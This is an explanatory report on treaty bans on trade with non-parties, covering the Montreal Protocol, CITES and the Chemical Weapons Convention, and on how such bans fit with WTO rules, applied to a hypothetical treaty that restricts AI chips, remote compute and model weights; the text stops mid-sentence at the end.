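# Treaty bans on trade with non-parties and WTO law: from ozone and chemical weapons to AI chips and models

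## What a non-party trade clause is and which trade rules it meets

A non-party trade clause is a treaty provision that requires the treaty's parties, the states that have joined it, to ban, limit or attach conditions to trade with states that have not. The best-known example is in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. Its *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), requires each party to ban imports of those chemicals from non-parties and exports to them. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, has a milder clause, and the Chemical Weapons Convention also restricts trade with non-parties. The WTO's *Matrix on Trade Measures Pursuant to Selected Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2003), a survey of 14 treaties, has a separate section for provisions on non-parties.

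These clauses raise a problem under World Trade Organization (WTO) law because WTO members have promised one another equal treatment, and a non-party trade clause deliberately treats outsiders worse. A treaty limiting the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems could raise the same problem, because its parties would probably want to keep the hardware and the models from non-parties, most of which would be WTO members. Whether the parties could do so lawfully depends on a few trade rules, the oldest of which date from 1947.

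### Why treaties restrict trade with outsiders

If twenty states agree by treaty to stop making a harmful chemical, demand for it remains, so a manufacturer can move its plant to a state outside the treaty and sell from there. The parties lose the industry and the harm continues as before. Economists call this leakage. Scott Barrett described the same mechanism for greenhouse gases in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). When only some countries cut their emissions, the others gain an advantage in carbon-heavy industries, and their emissions rise. A ban on trade with non-parties stops the relocated plant from selling to buyers in the treaty states, who are its best customers.

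Free riding is a related but separate worry, because a country outside the treaty may attract no factories and still benefit from an ozone layer that other countries paid to repair. De Anzizu (2023) argued in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, written for the Center for International Environmental Law, an advocacy group, that a treaty with no rules on outside trade can reward staying out, since non-parties can expand production and undercut industries in the states that signed. A trade ban removes that commercial reward but can't end free riding, because nobody can exclude a country from the ozone layer's protection.

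The remaining purpose is to make joining worthwhile. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that a country outside the ozone treaty stood to lose the controlled chemicals outright, while a party could give them up in stages. South Korea is the main example. Its output of the chemicals rose from 36 per cent of its consumption in 1989 to 52 per cent in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. But its electronics industry exported $13.5 billion of goods in 1989, and the treaty threatened that industry's access to the American and European markets. Korea joined in 1992. This suggests that the trade threat mattered but doesn't prove it, since Korea also stood to gain financial help, technical co-operation and a ten-year grace period, and the OECD thought it impossible to separate the effects of these. The incentive to join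 grows with membership, because each new party shrinks the market left to outsiders.

Barrett points out that a clause meant to neutralise leakage needs different drafting from one meant to deter. To neutralise leakage under a climate treaty, a party would tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them, which takes a lot of measurement. A deterrent can be blunt, because its purpose is to coerce, and ideally nobody ever has to apply it. But it has to hurt, and threats tend to become less credible as they become more severe. A deterrent also raises the question of who gave the parties the right to decide what an outsider ought to do. On Barrett's account, Montreal's threat was credible because carrying it out would also have prevented leakage, which the parties wanted anyway. An AI treaty would probably also need a clause that both deters and prevents leakage. Its chip-exporting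 parties would lose sales every time they enforced the clause, and their companies would lobby hard for exemptions if it only punished outsiders.

### Trade among parties, with outsiders and with rule-breakers

A single treaty can restrict trade among its parties, trade with non-parties, and trade with parties that break its rules. The Montreal Protocol does all three. The distinction matters because each kind of restriction affects states in a different legal position.

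Trade restrictions among parties often amount to permits and paperwork. In 1997 the Montreal parties agreed to license every import and export of the controlled chemicals, mainly to catch smugglers. According to the OECD, they also barred any party that still produces a chemical after its phase-out date from exporting used or recycled stocks of it. They rejected a harsher proposal to ban trade in the chemicals with any party that failed to set up a licensing system.

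A non-party trade clause needs these penalties. Without them, as Barrett notes, a state could join the treaty, escape the trade ban and then ignore its obligations. Most of the legal problems concern non-parties because, unlike a party that is penalized, they have not agreed to the treaty.

Non-party trade clauses also vary in strictness, and some are close to flat bans. Under the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, a party may not send waste to a non-party or take waste from one unless the two have a separate agreement with standards at least as environmentally sound as the convention's. The Montreal Protocol lets a non-party trade normally once a meeting of the parties has found that it fully complies with the treaty's controls. CITES lets parties accept comparable documents from non-parties. It matters who checks that a non-party's standards are equivalent. De Anzizu regards the Basel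 exemption as weak because the treaty's secretariat has no control over the separate agreements, so parties and non-parties can get round the treaty together. The Cartagena Protocol on biosafety has a more lenient provision, which requires parties to encourage non-parties to join but does not restrict their trade.

### The sample clause and State N

It is easier to test the law on a concrete text, so suppose that an AI treaty contains the following invented provision, the sample clause:

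> Parties may not supply advanced AI chips, remote compute or frontier model weights to non-parties.

State N, also invented, is a WTO member that has stayed outside the treaty. Its companies used to buy chips from a party and rent computing time there, and now they can do neither.

AI chips are processors that carry out the huge numbers of parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. Developers install them by the thousand in data centres. Remote compute is the use of such chips in another country over a network, usually rented from a cloud provider, so a developer in State N could train a model without importing any chips. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model and often modify it. "Frontier" weights are those of the most capable models at a given time. A treaty might control each of the three for a different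 reason. Chips are physical objects made by a small number of manufacturers, so governments can count and track them. Remote compute is the obvious way to get around a ban on chips. Weights are the finished product, and nobody can recall them once they have leaked. If the treaty limited dangerous training runs but left these three channels open, developers could move the work to State N, which would be another form of leakage.

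The clause does not restrict trade among the parties. They can keep selling one another chips, subject to any other rules in the treaty.

### The rules on equal treatment and export bans

The main rules for trade in goods are in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which dates from 1947 and is now part of the WTO agreements. The WTO's 1998 booklet *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* reprints the text with an introduction by the WTO secretariat. Three GATT articles bear directly on the sample clause.

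Article I:1 contains the most-favoured-nation rule. A member that grants "any advantage, favour, privilege or immunity" to a product "originating in or destined for any other country" must extend it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product from, or bound for, every other member. So each member can demand the best treatment that another member gives to any country. The words "destined for" bring in exports, which the sample clause restricts. Because the rule covers "any other country", the country demanding equal treatment must belong to the WTO, but the favoured country need not.

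Suppose a party's licensing office approves a shipment of chips to a buyer in another party but refuses to approve the same shipment to a buyer in State N, a non-party. The approval looks like an advantage that State N has not received. The party could reply that State N would get the same treatment if it joined the treaty, but it would then have to explain how an advantage that depends on joining a treaty can be unconditional.

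Article XI:1 prohibits trade bans whether or not they discriminate. Members may impose "no prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on imports or on "the exportation or sale for export of any product" bound for another member. The article expressly covers quotas and export licences. The WTO secretariat explains that it reflects a preference for import duties as the only form of protection at the border. An exception allows temporary export bans that relieve critical shortages of food or other essential goods, but a standing ban on chips for State N, adopted for safety reasons, does not look much like one. An export tax on chips would fall outside Article XI:1, but if it applied only to sales to State N, it would conflict with the most-favoured-nation rule.

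Article XIII:1 governs how a member administers a restriction. A member may restrict exports of a product to another member only if it has "similarly prohibited or restricted" exports of the like product to "all third countries". A state that banned chip exports to every country would satisfy Article XIII:1 but still breach Article XI:1. A state that applied the sample clause would, on the face of it, breach both articles.

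The GATT covers only goods. Renting out computing time is a service, so it falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). The GATS also applies the most-favoured-nation principle, although members could list particular services to exempt from it. A third agreement, on intellectual property (TRIPS), may apply to model weights, which do not clearly fall under any of the three.

A measure that breaches these rules may still be lawful under one of the GATT's exceptions. The general exceptions in Article XX permit measures for a list of aims, such as those "necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health", provided that the member does not apply them in an arbitrary or protectionist way. The security exception in Article XXI lets a member take certain actions "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests", and the GATS and TRIPS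 have near-identical provisions. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the exceptions as affirmative defences. They are considered only after another member has brought a complaint, and the member that relies on one has to prove that it applies.

De Anzizu takes a more permissive view, that WTO rules do not stop states from putting non-party trade clauses into treaties, so long as the restrictions on outsiders mirror those among the parties. Nothing in the GATT forbids signing such a treaty, but State N would challenge the national law that carries out the clause, and Articles I, XI and XIII apply to that law like any other. A treaty that abolishes a chemical can plausibly claim to meet the condition of matching restrictions, at least once the phase-out is complete. The sample clause fails it, because the parties keep trading chips with each other and only outsiders go without.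 An AI treaty might narrow the gap by requiring inspection and licensing of its own members' chips, but it would still allow them a supply that it denies to State N.

### Why the outsider's WTO membership matters

All three GATT articles protect other WTO members. A country outside the WTO cannot bring a WTO complaint against the sample clause, though it may have rights under another trade agreement. States are generally free to refuse to trade unless they have promised otherwise, so the clause conflicts with WTO rules only when a party to the AI treaty owes WTO obligations to the non-party it is cutting off, as it usually will. The conflict can also involve territories that are not states in the ordinary sense, since separate customs territories such as Hong Kong and Taiwan are WTO members in their own right.

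The parties to the AI treaty can agree among themselves, within limits, that its trade clause overrides WTO law, but they cannot agree to this on behalf of State N. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, a treaty can give an outside state neither duties nor rights "without its consent" (official British text, FCDO 1980). Article 35 adds that an outside state takes on an obligation only if it expressly accepts it in writing. To deprive State N of its right to equal treatment, the AI treaty would have to oblige it to accept discrimination, and State N has accepted no such obligation. Under Article 30(4)(b), when two states share only one of two conflicting treaties, the shared treaty governs their relations. The WTO agreements therefore govern relations between State N and a party to the AI treaty.

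The sample clause does not itself violate Article 34, because it imposes a duty only on the parties, who consented to it, and not on State N. But each party may be unable to keep both its new promise to its treaty partners to stop supplying State N and its older promise to State N not to discriminate against it.

Moving the arrangement inside the WTO would not remove the need for consent either. Some WTO agreements are plurilateral, meaning that only some members have signed them, and under the WTO's founding agreement they create no rights or obligations for members that have not accepted them. The main qualification to the need for consent in the Vienna Convention is Article 38, under which a treaty rule can come to bind outsiders once states recognise it as customary law, but this would be little help to a new AI treaty.

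### The order of questions

The drafter of the sample clause and a WTO panel judging a complaint about it have to work through much the same list. The drafter does so in advance and can still change the text, while the panel takes the clause as written and considers only the claims and defences that the two sides raise.

1. Is the non-party a WTO member? If not, it has no WTO claim.
2. Is the restricted item a good, a service or intellectual property, and which agreement therefore applies? For the sample clause the answer may differ between chips, remote compute and model weights.
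3. Does the restriction breach that agreement? For chips, this means testing it against Articles I:1, XI:1 and XIII:1 of the GATT.
4. If it does, do the general exceptions justify it as a way of protecting life or conserving resources?
5. Does the security exception justify it instead?
6. If neither exception applies, is there legal cover elsewhere, such as the rules on conflicting treaties, a waiver from the WTO's members or an agreed interpretation of the WTO agreements?
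7. What wording gives the clause its best chance under the answers so far, and what can State N do if it complains anyway, or retaliates without complaining?

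## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-parties

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol addressed several of those questions in Article 4 in 1987, and the parties have had more than thirty years to find out how well it works. The article looks complicated, with paragraphs numbered "1 sept" and "2 quin", but most of it is repetition. Whenever the parties brought a new group of chemicals under the treaty, they copied the old bans and put in the new group's name.

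The Montreal Protocol first controlled CFCs, which were used to cool refrigerators, propel aerosols and clean circuit boards, and halons, which were used to put out fires. The parties later added HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to ozone, and most recently HFCs, which do not damage ozone but are strong greenhouse gases.

### What Article 4 bans

Paragraph 1 bans imports of the controlled chemicals from any "State not party to this Protocol", and paragraph 2 bans exports to those states. In the 1987 text, the import ban bound every party, but the export ban bound only developing countries, starting in 1993. A chemical company in Europe could therefore have kept selling CFCs to non-parties after its competitors in poorer countries had to stop. Amendments agreed in London in 1990 and Copenhagen in 1992 extended the export ban to all parties.

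The treaty's formula for consumption also gave exporting countries a reason to press their customers to join. The treaty caps each party's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a party could normally export its surplus and stay under the cap. From 1993, as the OECD explains, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, so any tonne still exported to a non-party counted against the exporter's own allowance.

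The main bans start on these dates:

| Chemicals | Import ban | Export ban |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | January 1990 | January 1993 |
| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride, methyl chloroform | August 1993 | August 1993 |
| HCFCs | January 2004 | January 2004 |
| HFCs | January 2033 | January 2033 |

A non-party could easily evade a ban on raw chemicals by exporting refrigerators that contain CFCs. Paragraph 3 therefore required the parties to list products containing the chemicals and to stop importing those products from non-parties. The first list took effect in May 1992, and parties then had a year to impose the ban. The list covers vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pre-polymers. A party could opt out by objecting to the list. The parties never drew up lists for the chemicals they added later.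 Those chemicals were due to be phased out before a product ban could start, and the main producers had joined by then, so the OECD reports that making more lists seemed not worth the effort.

Paragraph 4 covers goods made with the chemicals but no longer containing them. In the late 1980s these included a huge range of products, from electronics to flash-frozen food. The treaty required the parties to decide whether a ban on these goods was feasible, and in 1992, in UNEP's *Decision IV/27*, they asked their technical panel to find out. The panel reported that inspectors could sometimes detect traces of the chemicals, at great expense, but that other goods, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents, would have no traces left to detect. In 1993, in UNEP's *Decision V/17*, the parties accepted that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage and asked the panel to look again from time to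 time. The OECD thought the idea was unlikely to be revived.

The rules on technology are weaker. A party only has to "discourage" exports to non-parties of technology for making and using the chemicals, although the current text adds that it must do so "to the fullest practicable extent". Paragraph 6 is stricter, perhaps because governments control the money involved. It bars parties from offering new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. Paragraph 7 exempts equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals and technology for replacing them, which the parties wanted non-parties to have.

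The last two operative paragraphs determine which states are treated as non-parties. A non-party qualifies for the equivalence exemption in paragraph 8 only if it submits data and a meeting of the parties finds it "in full compliance" with the required controls. These include Article 4 itself, so an exempt non-party must apply the trade ban to other non-parties and cannot serve as a transit point for their trade. The 1987 text exempted only imports from the compliant state, but the parties later extended the exemption to exports.

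Under paragraph 9, a state that has joined the Protocol but has not agreed to the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical. Each amendment needs its own ratification. In 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol but only 72 had ratified the Copenhagen Amendment, so more than half the members counted as non-parties for some purposes.

### The 1987 sub-group on trade

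The negotiators knew that the ban might conflict with the GATT. In February 1987, seven months before they signed the Protocol, a sub-group on trade met in Vienna to consider the problem. UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records the sub-group's provisional conclusion that Article XX(b) of the GATT, the exception for protecting life and health, would permit any discrimination between parties and non-parties. The sub-group thought that Article XX(g), on conserving exhaustible natural resources, might also permit it.

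The sub-group's opinion depended on someone having "clearly demonstrated that the measures were not arbitrary or unjustifiable", which is close to the language of the chapeau of GATT Article XX. The sub-group did not explain how anyone would demonstrate this, and it had no authority to interpret the GATT. Its members were negotiating an ozone treaty, so their opinion is good evidence of what the drafters believed but much weaker evidence of what a trade panel would have held.

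Several experts went further and argued that there would be no discrimination at all if the restrictions spared non-parties that could show full compliance with the controls. The treaty would then distinguish between countries by what they did about CFCs rather than by what they had signed. The sub-group's draft article included such an exemption in almost every paragraph, in square brackets to show that the text was unsettled. The final article kept it as paragraph 8. For technology exports, the draft offered a choice of "ban", "restrict" or "discourage", and the negotiators eventually chose "discourage", the weakest. The sub-group left exports of the chemicals themselves for later discussion.

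The experts' argument is attractive but it doesn't do everything they wanted. It answers a charge of discrimination, whereas Article XI:1 of the GATT prohibits import and export bans even when they treat every country alike. A party would still have needed Article XX to defend a ban on trade with a non-compliant state. (How WTO adjudicators have since read that article is a separate matter.)

Read literally, paragraph 8 also leaves some discrimination by membership. Article 5 of the Protocol gives developing countries that join an extra ten years to meet the controls, but paragraph 8 requires non-parties to comply with the controls and does not mention Article 5. A developing country outside the treaty would therefore have to meet the rich countries' timetable to qualify for an exemption, while one inside the treaty would have ten more years.

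### The exemption in practice

The parties first used paragraph 8 at their meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia starting on 1 January 1993, when the export ban on the main CFCs began, until the Protocol entered into force for the country. Colombia had sent data showing full compliance both to the treaty's secretariat and to the meeting.

Other countries got a quicker and looser procedure. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, any non-party that notified the secretariat of its compliance and submitted supporting data by 31 March 1993 could be exempt from the export bans until the next meeting. In effect, the parties accepted these countries' claims for a few months before checking the data.

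The parties were stricter at their next meeting. In UNEP's *Decision V/3* they told the reporting states that the restrictions applied to all non-parties except Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey, which had asked for more time to finish ratifying the London Amendment. These four kept their exemption for another year, provided they sent compliance data for 1993 as well. The parties added that any future exemption would have to meet paragraph 8 in full.

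So in these early cases the exemption mostly served countries that were already preparing to join. Its later use looks similar. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* includes exemptions under the Beijing Amendment of 1999 for Belgium, Poland, Portugal and Tajikistan, all of them already parties to the Protocol itself. None of these decisions shows a state using paragraph 8 as a permanent alternative to joining, although nothing in the text forbids it.

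The hardest argument about who was a non-party concerned HCFCs. The Copenhagen Amendment limited their consumption and the Beijing Amendment limited their production, so it was unclear whether a state that had accepted only the Copenhagen Amendment had "agreed to be bound by the control measures in effect". It was also unclear whether a developing country could be a non-party to HCFC limits that would not apply to any developing country until 2016.

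In 2003 the parties agreed by consensus, in UNEP's *Decision XV/3*, that developing countries would not count as non-parties for HCFCs until their own limits began. Every other state had to accept both amendments to avoid being treated as a non-party. A state that had not yet done so was exempt until the end of the 2005 meeting if it declared that it intended to ratify, certified that it complied with the Copenhagen controls and sent data. The parties later brought the developing countries' limits forward to 2013, and UNEP's *Decision XX/9* moved the trade date to match.

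### Taiwan, which could not join

Paragraph 8 and the grace periods suit a country that is able to ratify. Taiwan was not, because the Protocol is open only to states and most governments did not recognise Taiwan as a state. British government letters from early 1993, kept in a Foreign Office file on Hong Kong, show how Britain, a party to the Protocol, dealt with this. Britain had a practical interest because Hong Kong, then a British territory, traded CFCs with Taiwan, and there were British-owned production facilities in Taiwan.

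The parties had tried to settle the matter at Copenhagen and failed. According to the Foreign Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), British officials had sounded out other governments on either a formal decision of the meeting or an informal understanding of how to read Article 4. Then Taiwan made a public statement at the meeting, which ended any hope of Chinese agreement. The parties could have outvoted China with a two-thirds majority, but Hogwood, the official who wrote the letter, doubted that anyone would risk China leaving the treaty.

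The remaining question was how to read the treaty's wording. Ian Fletcher, a trade official, compared two readings in the Department of Trade and Industry's *Montreal Protocol* (1993), a letter to the Foreign Office. On the first, Taiwan was not a state, so it could not be a "State not party", and trade could continue. On the second, Taiwan was not a state party, so the ban applied. Fletcher preferred the first. In an internal minute, also titled *Montreal Protocol* (1993), the Foreign Office's assistant legal adviser, Jill Barrett (not the economist Scott Barrett), called that reading legitimate but "rather literal" and not fully in keeping with the treaty's environmental aims. She left the choice to the policy officials, but suggested that if they took the first reading, they could argue that the second might make a ban on trade with Taiwan impossible to lift unless the parties agreed on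 a solution. Paragraph 8 would have been little use, since it too refers to a "State" and requires a decision by a meeting at which China had a seat.

Fletcher's reasons had more to do with the GATT. Taiwan was applying to join it as a separate customs territory, as Hong Kong had done, and as a member it would have a right to equal treatment. If Taiwan had brought its CFC policy into line with the Protocol and Europe banned the trade anyway, the ban would be, in Fletcher's words, "gratuitous (and thus probably GATT-illegal)".

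In a second letter that February, Fletcher argued that if Taiwan did not comply, parties could impose the Protocol's restrictions on their own authority and defend them under Article XX. He thought protecting the ozone layer plainly met the test in paragraph (b). The chapeau forbids unjustifiable discrimination "between countries where the same conditions prevail", and Fletcher considered a government's policy on CFCs to be one of those conditions. Parties could therefore treat countries that control CFCs differently from those that don't. By the same reasoning, he thought that if Europe restricted trade with other GATT members for failing to control CFCs, it would also have to restrict trade with a Taiwan that failed to control them.

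This was one official's opinion, and no panel ever tested it. But Fletcher largely agreed with the experts of 1987 that the lawful dividing line was conduct, and he was considering a territory to which the treaty's own exemption did not clearly apply.

Britain settled on the literal reading. Hogwood admitted that the parties would lose their leverage as a result, since they could tell Taiwan that they expected it to comply but would find this hard to enforce. The European Commission, however, thought the ban covered Taiwan, because the European regulation that implemented Article 4 referred to "non-parties" and not to states. British officials lobbied for the regulation to use the treaty's phrase. The Foreign Office's *Montreal Protocol* (1993) reports that by June 1993 the Commission's new draft used "any State not party" in several articles, but not consistently. The dispute arose from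 the treaty's use of the word "State", and its drafters would have avoided it by mentioning customs territories.

### Did the ban bring countries in?

Every country eventually joined the Protocol, and people often credit the trade ban. The evidence for that view comes heavily from one example, South Korea. The OECD bases its account of that example on Duncan Brack's *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* (1996), which it also recommends for further examples of countries that seem to have joined because of the ban.

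Korea is a better example than it first appears, because money explains so little of its decision. The Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of complying, was expected to offer much less than Korea first estimated the change would cost, and Korea later accepted a request not to draw on the Fund at all. Korea's electronics exports were threatened largely by paragraph 4, which covers goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, because the CFCs used to clean circuit boards left no residue. Korea joined in 1992, and a year later the parties found that they couldn't enforce such a ban. The threat seems to have worked before anybody had checked whether the ban was practical, and a later treaty should not count on the same thing happening.

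For many other countries the Fund probably mattered more, at least at first. The trade provisions were in the text from 1987 and the import ban took effect in January 1990, but the OECD found that very few developing countries apart from Mexico joined until after the London meeting that year. In London the parties agreed to set up the Fund with $160 million for 1991 to 1993. They assessed a further $80 million to cover the accession of India and China, which had made it clear that they would not join without adequate help. Both had home markets large enough to support their own production, so losing foreign supplies posed little threat. China's consumption of the main CFCs and halons, weighted by the damage they do to the ozone layer, nearly doubled from 46,600 tonnes in 1986 to 90,900 tonnes in 1994.

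According to the OECD, the two incentives worked in sequence. The Fund brought in India and China, and once they had joined, the trade ban made joining the better choice for almost every other country. This account of the incentives seems right, but the OECD also lists reasons unrelated to either, including public alarm about the ozone hole and clear signals from multinational companies that they were giving up the chemicals. DuPont, the main American producer, announced in 1986 that substitutes could be on the market in volume within five years.

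Accession dates do not show which of these explanations is right. The Dutch government's treaty database (overheid.nl, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer*) shows that Algeria joined in October 1992 and Antigua and Barbuda in December 1992, just before the export ban began, but the parties also formally established the Fund that December. Albania and Angola stayed out until 1999 and 2000, respectively, despite the ban.

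Membership grew as follows. The 1997 figures come from the OECD, the October 2007 figures from a list headed *Status of Ratification*, and the last row from the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, which dates universal membership of the Protocol itself to 2009.

| Year | Protocol | London Amendment | Copenhagen Amendment | Beijing Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
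| 1997 | 163 | 116 | 72 | not yet agreed |
| 2007 | 191 | 186 | 179 | 134 |
| 2014 | all | all | all | all |

The Beijing column may be the most useful evidence here. In October 2007, 57 members had still not ratified that amendment. Developing countries among them would be treated as non-parties for HCFCs from 1 January 2013 if they did not ratify, and all 57 had ratified by the end of 2014. In UNEP's *Decision XXIV/2*, in 2012, the parties addressed how paragraph 8 applied to seven countries that had not yet ratified, including Kenya, Ecuador and Bahrain. The creation of the Fund cannot explain these late ratifications, since the Fund had existed for two decades. Money for phasing out HCFCs might partly explain them, as might the general habit of ratifying amendments late.

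The OECD found very few documented cases of leakage, in which factories move to escape the controls. The ban may have prevented it, but it could also be rare because nearly every country joined for other reasons, leaving factories with nowhere to move.

### The HFC ban from 2033

Once every state had joined the Protocol, the ban applied to nobody. The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which brought HFCs under the Protocol, created a new group of potential non-parties, the states that do not ratify it. Its limits on HFCs took effect in 2019, but its trade bans start on 1 January 2033, provided that at least seventy parties have ratified, according to the official British text, the FCDO's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024).

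That condition is no longer in doubt. The WTO secretariat counted 50 parties, out of almost 200, that had not ratified the amendment. Its count is undated and the number has probably fallen since, so 50 is best read as an upper limit for 2026. The amendment takes effect for a new member on the ninetieth day after it ratifies, so a state that ratifies by early October 2032 will be bound by it when the bans begin. A state that misses that date could still ask for an exemption under paragraph 8.

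The long delay also avoids a repeat of the HCFC dispute. The amendment divides developing countries into two groups, with limits that start in 2024 and 2028. Both groups will have begun actual cuts by 2033, so no country will be able to say that the controls do not yet apply to states like it.

The HFC ban is narrower than the original in that it covers the chemicals but has no counterpart to paragraph 3, so Article 4 will not stop a non-party from exporting air conditioners filled with HFCs if it can obtain the HFCs. But the ban is harder on non-parties in another way. The parties are phasing CFCs out but only phasing HFCs down, to 15 or 20 per cent of their baselines, so they can keep trading HFCs with one another indefinitely, but not with non-parties. The sample clause would divide the market for AI chips in the same way.

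Hong Kong is one of several governments that have acted early. It extended its ban on trade with non-parties to HFCs on 1 December 2025, seven years ahead of time. Its entry in the WTO's database of trade restrictions, *Hong Kong, China #5098 (v.8)*, gives Article XX(b) as the justification, the same exception that the sub-group chose in 1987.

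## How CITES and the Chemical Weapons Convention treat non-parties

Unlike the Montreal Protocol, which starts from a ban, CITES lets its parties trade with a non-party if each shipment has documents roughly equivalent to those a party would issue. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers chemicals ranging from nerve agents to a cosmetics ingredient, so it bans trade with non-parties in the more dangerous ones and requires a written guarantee for the rest.

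### The CITES permit system

CITES took effect in 1975 and now covers more than 38,000 species of animals and plants, by the WTO's count. It controls what crosses a border, and it does so with permits. New Zealand summarised the system for trade negotiators in the WTO's *Negotiations under Paragraph 31(i) of the Doha Ministerial Declaration* (2002). The permits depend on which of three lists, called appendices, a species is on:

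- Appendix I covers species threatened with extinction. The exporting and importing countries must both issue a permit, and they may do so only in exceptional circumstances.
- Appendix II covers species that could become threatened if nobody controlled the trade. The exporting country must issue a permit, after finding that the export will not harm the species' survival and that the seller obtained the specimen legally.
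- Appendix III covers species that one country protects at home and wants other countries' help with.

A non-party has no CITES authority to issue these permits. Under Article X of CITES (1973), a party may instead accept "comparable documentation" from the non-party's own authorities if it "substantially conforms" with the treaty's requirements. This applies to both exports and imports. Acceptance is optional, so a non-party has no right under CITES to have even fully conforming documents accepted.

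The parties set out what they expect of those papers in CITES's *Resolution Conf. 9.5 (Rev. CoP16)*. The resolution is only a recommendation, but CITES's online listing, *Trade with States not party to the Convention*, shows it as still active.

Suppose a dealer in a country outside CITES sells python skins to a tannery in Italy, and the python is on Appendix II. The export document must carry the name, stamp and signature of a competent authority, identify the species and certify where the skins came from. It must also certify that a scientific institution has advised that the export will not harm the species, and that nobody broke the exporting country's laws to get the skins. If the Italian officials doubt the scientific advice, they should ask for a copy. They should also check that the exporting country has sent the CITES secretariat details of its authority and scientific institution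 within the past two years. If everything is in order, Italy can admit the skins.

Under CITES, a dealer in a non-party country can ship python skins to Italy with the right documents from the dealer's own government. The Montreal Protocol was stricter. In 1995, Italian customs would have had to turn away a drum of CFCs from a non-party, whatever its paperwork, unless a meeting of the parties had already exempted the whole country.

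CITES and the ozone treaty differ for a good reason. CITES applies to individual animals and plants, and a document can show whether each one was taken legally and sustainably. The ozone treaty's limits apply to a whole country, and no document attached to a drum of CFCs can show that the country is complying. AI chips are more like CFCs, because documents could identify a chip's buyer but not show whether the buyer's country controls dangerous training runs.

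The CITES parties don't fully trust non-parties' documents either. They noted in the resolution that illegal traders, particularly in Appendix I species, seek routes through non-parties, and they recommended conditions that apply only to trade with non-parties. A party should allow trade with a non-party in wild Appendix I specimens only in special cases, where it helps conserve the species or benefits the specimens, and only after consulting the secretariat. Imports of captive-bred Appendix I animals need the secretariat's favourable advice. The conditions on documents also cover goods in transit, even between two non-parties. CITES therefore discriminates by membership, though mostly for species that parties hardly trade among themselves.

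### Trade suspensions under CITES

CITES members can also face trade suspensions. The Standing Committee, a group of parties that oversees the treaty between full meetings, can recommend that all parties suspend trade with a member country. Under a 2013 decision, countries faced this recommendation if they had been members for 20 years or more and still had no adequate law to carry out the treaty, unless they submitted a final draft law or a suitable timetable by the deadline.

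The resolution on non-parties provides a similar remedy. If a party believes that a non-party is exporting Appendix II or III species in a way that threatens their survival, it should first consult that country's authorities. If that fails, it can reject the country's permits under Article X or take stricter measures under Article XIV. The right to take stricter measures applies to trade with parties and non-parties alike, so parties have the same legal basis for following a recommended suspension against either. The CITES secretariat has treated compliance and non-party trade as connected, suggesting that the parties add part of a set of compliance recommendations to the resolution on non-party trade.

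CITES recommends suspending trade with parties and non-parties for the same failures, so a suspension looks less like a punishment for not joining, which helps if a country complains to the WTO. But the recommendation isn't binding, so a party that follows it has chosen to restrict trade and can't say that the treaty forced it to. Article XIV of CITES also preserves the parties' obligations under treaties on "other aspects of trade", which gives a party little help in arguing that CITES overrides the GATT.

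### The Chemical Weapons Convention's three schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect on 29 April 1997. It bans chemical weapons outright, but many of the chemicals that can go into a weapon also go into plastics, dyes and cement. The Convention therefore sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to the danger they pose and how much industry uses them. The treaty's Verification Annex sets different trade rules for each schedule. Rautenbach and Kumar, in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, describe these rules from inside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty.

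**Schedule 1** covers weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and the last ingredients needed to make them, all of which have little or no peaceful use. A party may send them only to another party, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. The recipient may not pass them on to a third country, and a party's total may not exceed one tonne. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before the transfer, except for tiny medical quantities of the toxin saxitoxin. Non-parties lose little by being excluded from this trade, because even parties may receive very little.

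**Schedule 2** covers chemicals with fairly small commercial uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to dye textiles and to make mustard gas. Parties may trade these chemicals with one another in any quantity, as long as they declare the annual totals. Since 29 April 2000 they have not been allowed to export them to non-parties or import them from non-parties. A German supplier can sell thiodiglycol to a textile firm in Tunisia, which is a party, but not to one in Egypt, a non-party.

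Non-parties had three years' notice of this ban. From 1997 to 2000 parties could still export Schedule 2 chemicals to them with an end-use certificate, a written undertaking about what the recipient will do with the goods. In May 2000, less than three weeks after the ban began, the parties agreed to exempt mixtures containing 1 per cent or less of the more dangerous Schedule 2 chemicals, or 10 per cent or less of the others. They also exempted consumer goods packaged for retail sale or individual use. The ozone negotiators had worried that non-parties would get round their ban by exporting finished products, but consumer goods are presumably hard to turn into chemical weapons.

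**Schedule 3** contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, such as phosgene, for plastics, and triethanolamine, for cosmetics and cement. Parties may export them to non-parties, but must take "the necessary measures to ensure" that the recipients use them only for permitted purposes. According to the treaty text in Acts Online's *Transfers to States not party to this Convention*, the exporting party must at least obtain a certificate from the recipient state, stating:

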